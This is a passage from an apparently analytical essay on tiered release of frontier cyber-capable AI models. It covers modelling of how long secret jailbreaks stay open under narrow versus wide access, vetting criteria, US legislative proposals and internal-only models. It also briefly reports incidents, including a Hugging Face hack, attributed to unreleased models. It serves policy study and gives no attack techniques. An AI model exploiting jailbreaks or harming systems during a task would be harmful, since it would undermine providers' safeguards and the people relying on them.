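The rule works only if the provider hears about the jailbreaks. If it learns of only half of them, the expected total rises to about 8.6. The first group should therefore include people who are likely to try hard and report what they find. A handful of large corporate partners may be a poor choice, since their staff have little reason to attack the model. The first stage also has to be large enough. With 500 hours, the chance of finding a jailbreak would be only 18%, even at the higher rate.

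The GPT-5.6 preview resembled a first stage, but it apparently had no agreed rule for ending it. OpenAI said at the time that it was still working with the government on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

### The case for wide access

The best argument for wide access is that defenders need these models too. Within about two months, Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 partners would be 0.1% of that group even if it numbered only 200,000.

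The defenders' head start also lasts only until attackers get a comparable model, and defenders who are still waiting for approval at that point get no benefit from it. In early June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. Later that month, the Chinese security company 360 announced a tool that it described as equal to Mythos, according to the Center for AI Safety.

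However, Anthropic says the slowest part of the work is now checking, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. A volunteer who maintains a popular program and already can't keep up with reports would gain little if ten thousand more people could generate them. This weakens the case for giving everyone the model, but not for giving everyone finished patches. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software.

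Wide access also brings in more honest people who might report a jailbreak. Suppose a secret jailbreak stays open until an honest user also finds and reports it, which takes two months on average in the public tier. In a vetted tier with a hundredth of the probing hours, it would take 200 months. The vetted tier would have a hundredth as many secret jailbreaks, but each would last a hundred times as long, so their total time open would be the same.

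The provider will replace the model long before the 200 months are up. Anthropic released three versions of Fable in less than six months, and a new version often disables old jailbreaks. Narrow access therefore still reduces the danger from secret jailbreaks, but by less than a hundredfold.

### Who loses from narrow access

Narrow access favours large organisations. To get Red Team Access, an established testing company needs only one recognised credential, such as public credit for a recently discovered flaw. A smaller firm without one must show at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work for a client. Every organisation in that tier also needs background checks and company-controlled devices, which a large company probably already has. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's ability to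 strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a big security vendor can demonstrate more easily than a small hospital's IT department.

Both companies admit individuals, and Anthropic says Defense Access is for people including open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters. But independent researchers, however skilled, can't apply for either company's Red tier. That is a loss for defence, because a few exceptional people make a large share of the finds in bug bounty programmes, and some of them work alone.

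Still, a provider can't treat every applicant alike. It has far less evidence about an unknown individual than about a bank, and admitting the wrong person to a tier that allows exploit development could cause serious harm. It might be able to admit more small applicants without lowering the standard by accepting independent references, for example from maintainers of software the applicant has helped secure.

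Foreign users have had the least reliable access. The June export order was aimed at them, and when the government relented, it first let only US organisations back onto Mythos 5. Defenders abroad waited longer, including any Glasswing partners who had just moved to the new model. In September, Mythos 5.1 was again available only to US organisations at first, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to include international partners. OpenAI also doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

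The security argument for these limits is that a US provider and its government can more easily check a US company and act against it. But companies everywhere run much of the same software, so if a maintainer in Europe can't use the best tools to find a flaw in a widely used program, its American users stay exposed too. A foreign business could also lose the model overnight for reasons unrelated to its own conduct, as happened in June.

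### Laws and proposals on release

Existing state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A document from OpenAI explains how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. Rules like these help outsiders judge a provider's decisions about access but largely leave them to the provider.

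Three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
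- **The SAFE AI Act** is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Celeste Maloy, a Republican, backs the last of these. She, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer had presented an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

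None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would have let the federal government block models and also overridden state AI laws.

Whether any of this becomes law depends partly on President Trump. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto any AI regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But Hashim and colleagues point out that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The cases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 support this, since the government influenced who could use each model and when, without a law setting out the criteria.

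On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes five elements for legislation, including mandatory testing and outside evaluators with access to the labs. Under his plan, the government could block a model's training, internal use or public release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants the government to follow a defined procedure "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which Anthropic complained about in June.

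According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei would also hold back models that reach a given level of capability without matching safety and security. Parekh considers the combination close to a licence to train. It would suit the problem of jailbreaks better than a limit on computing power, because a provider could sell a more capable model once it had shown that its safeguards were strong enough.

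Amodei's November principles are an outline, so there is reason to wait for the wording of a bill. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged that draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. The November principles are much stronger on this point.

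A power to block releases would be more useful if the regulator could also approve a model for some tiers and not others. The government did this informally on 26 June, when it allowed Mythos 5 back for selected US organisations while Fable 5 stayed off the market. If a regulator could only approve or block a model for everyone, it would have to cut off vetted defenders too when it was worried about one public jailbreak.

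### Models that stay inside the company

The narrowest tier is the company's own staff. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release the stronger models. Some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others doubt that the companies should train new ones at all.

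Keeping a model unreleased prevents customer jailbreaks, but the risks of the vetted tier remain. An employee can misuse the model, and a thief who copies its weights gets it without the hosted safeguards. An unreleased model can also cause harm without anyone misusing it. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

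Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point to Mills, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company has postponed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights. Stanton reports that it now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards once a model in development reaches its "Critical" level, even if the company has no plans to release it.

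The objection to narrow access is also strongest for internal-only use, because only the developer benefits directly from the model. Outside defenders couldn't use it to prepare for a rival or a thief releasing something similar. Mills describes one option, which is for the companies to offer products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics, without opening the model itself to the public. Anthropic's code scanner already works this way with Mythos. Such a product can spread much of the benefit if its outputs are easy to check and hard to misuse, as software patches usually are. But it is harder to design one for open-ended research, where scientists need to ask the model questions that nobody planned for.
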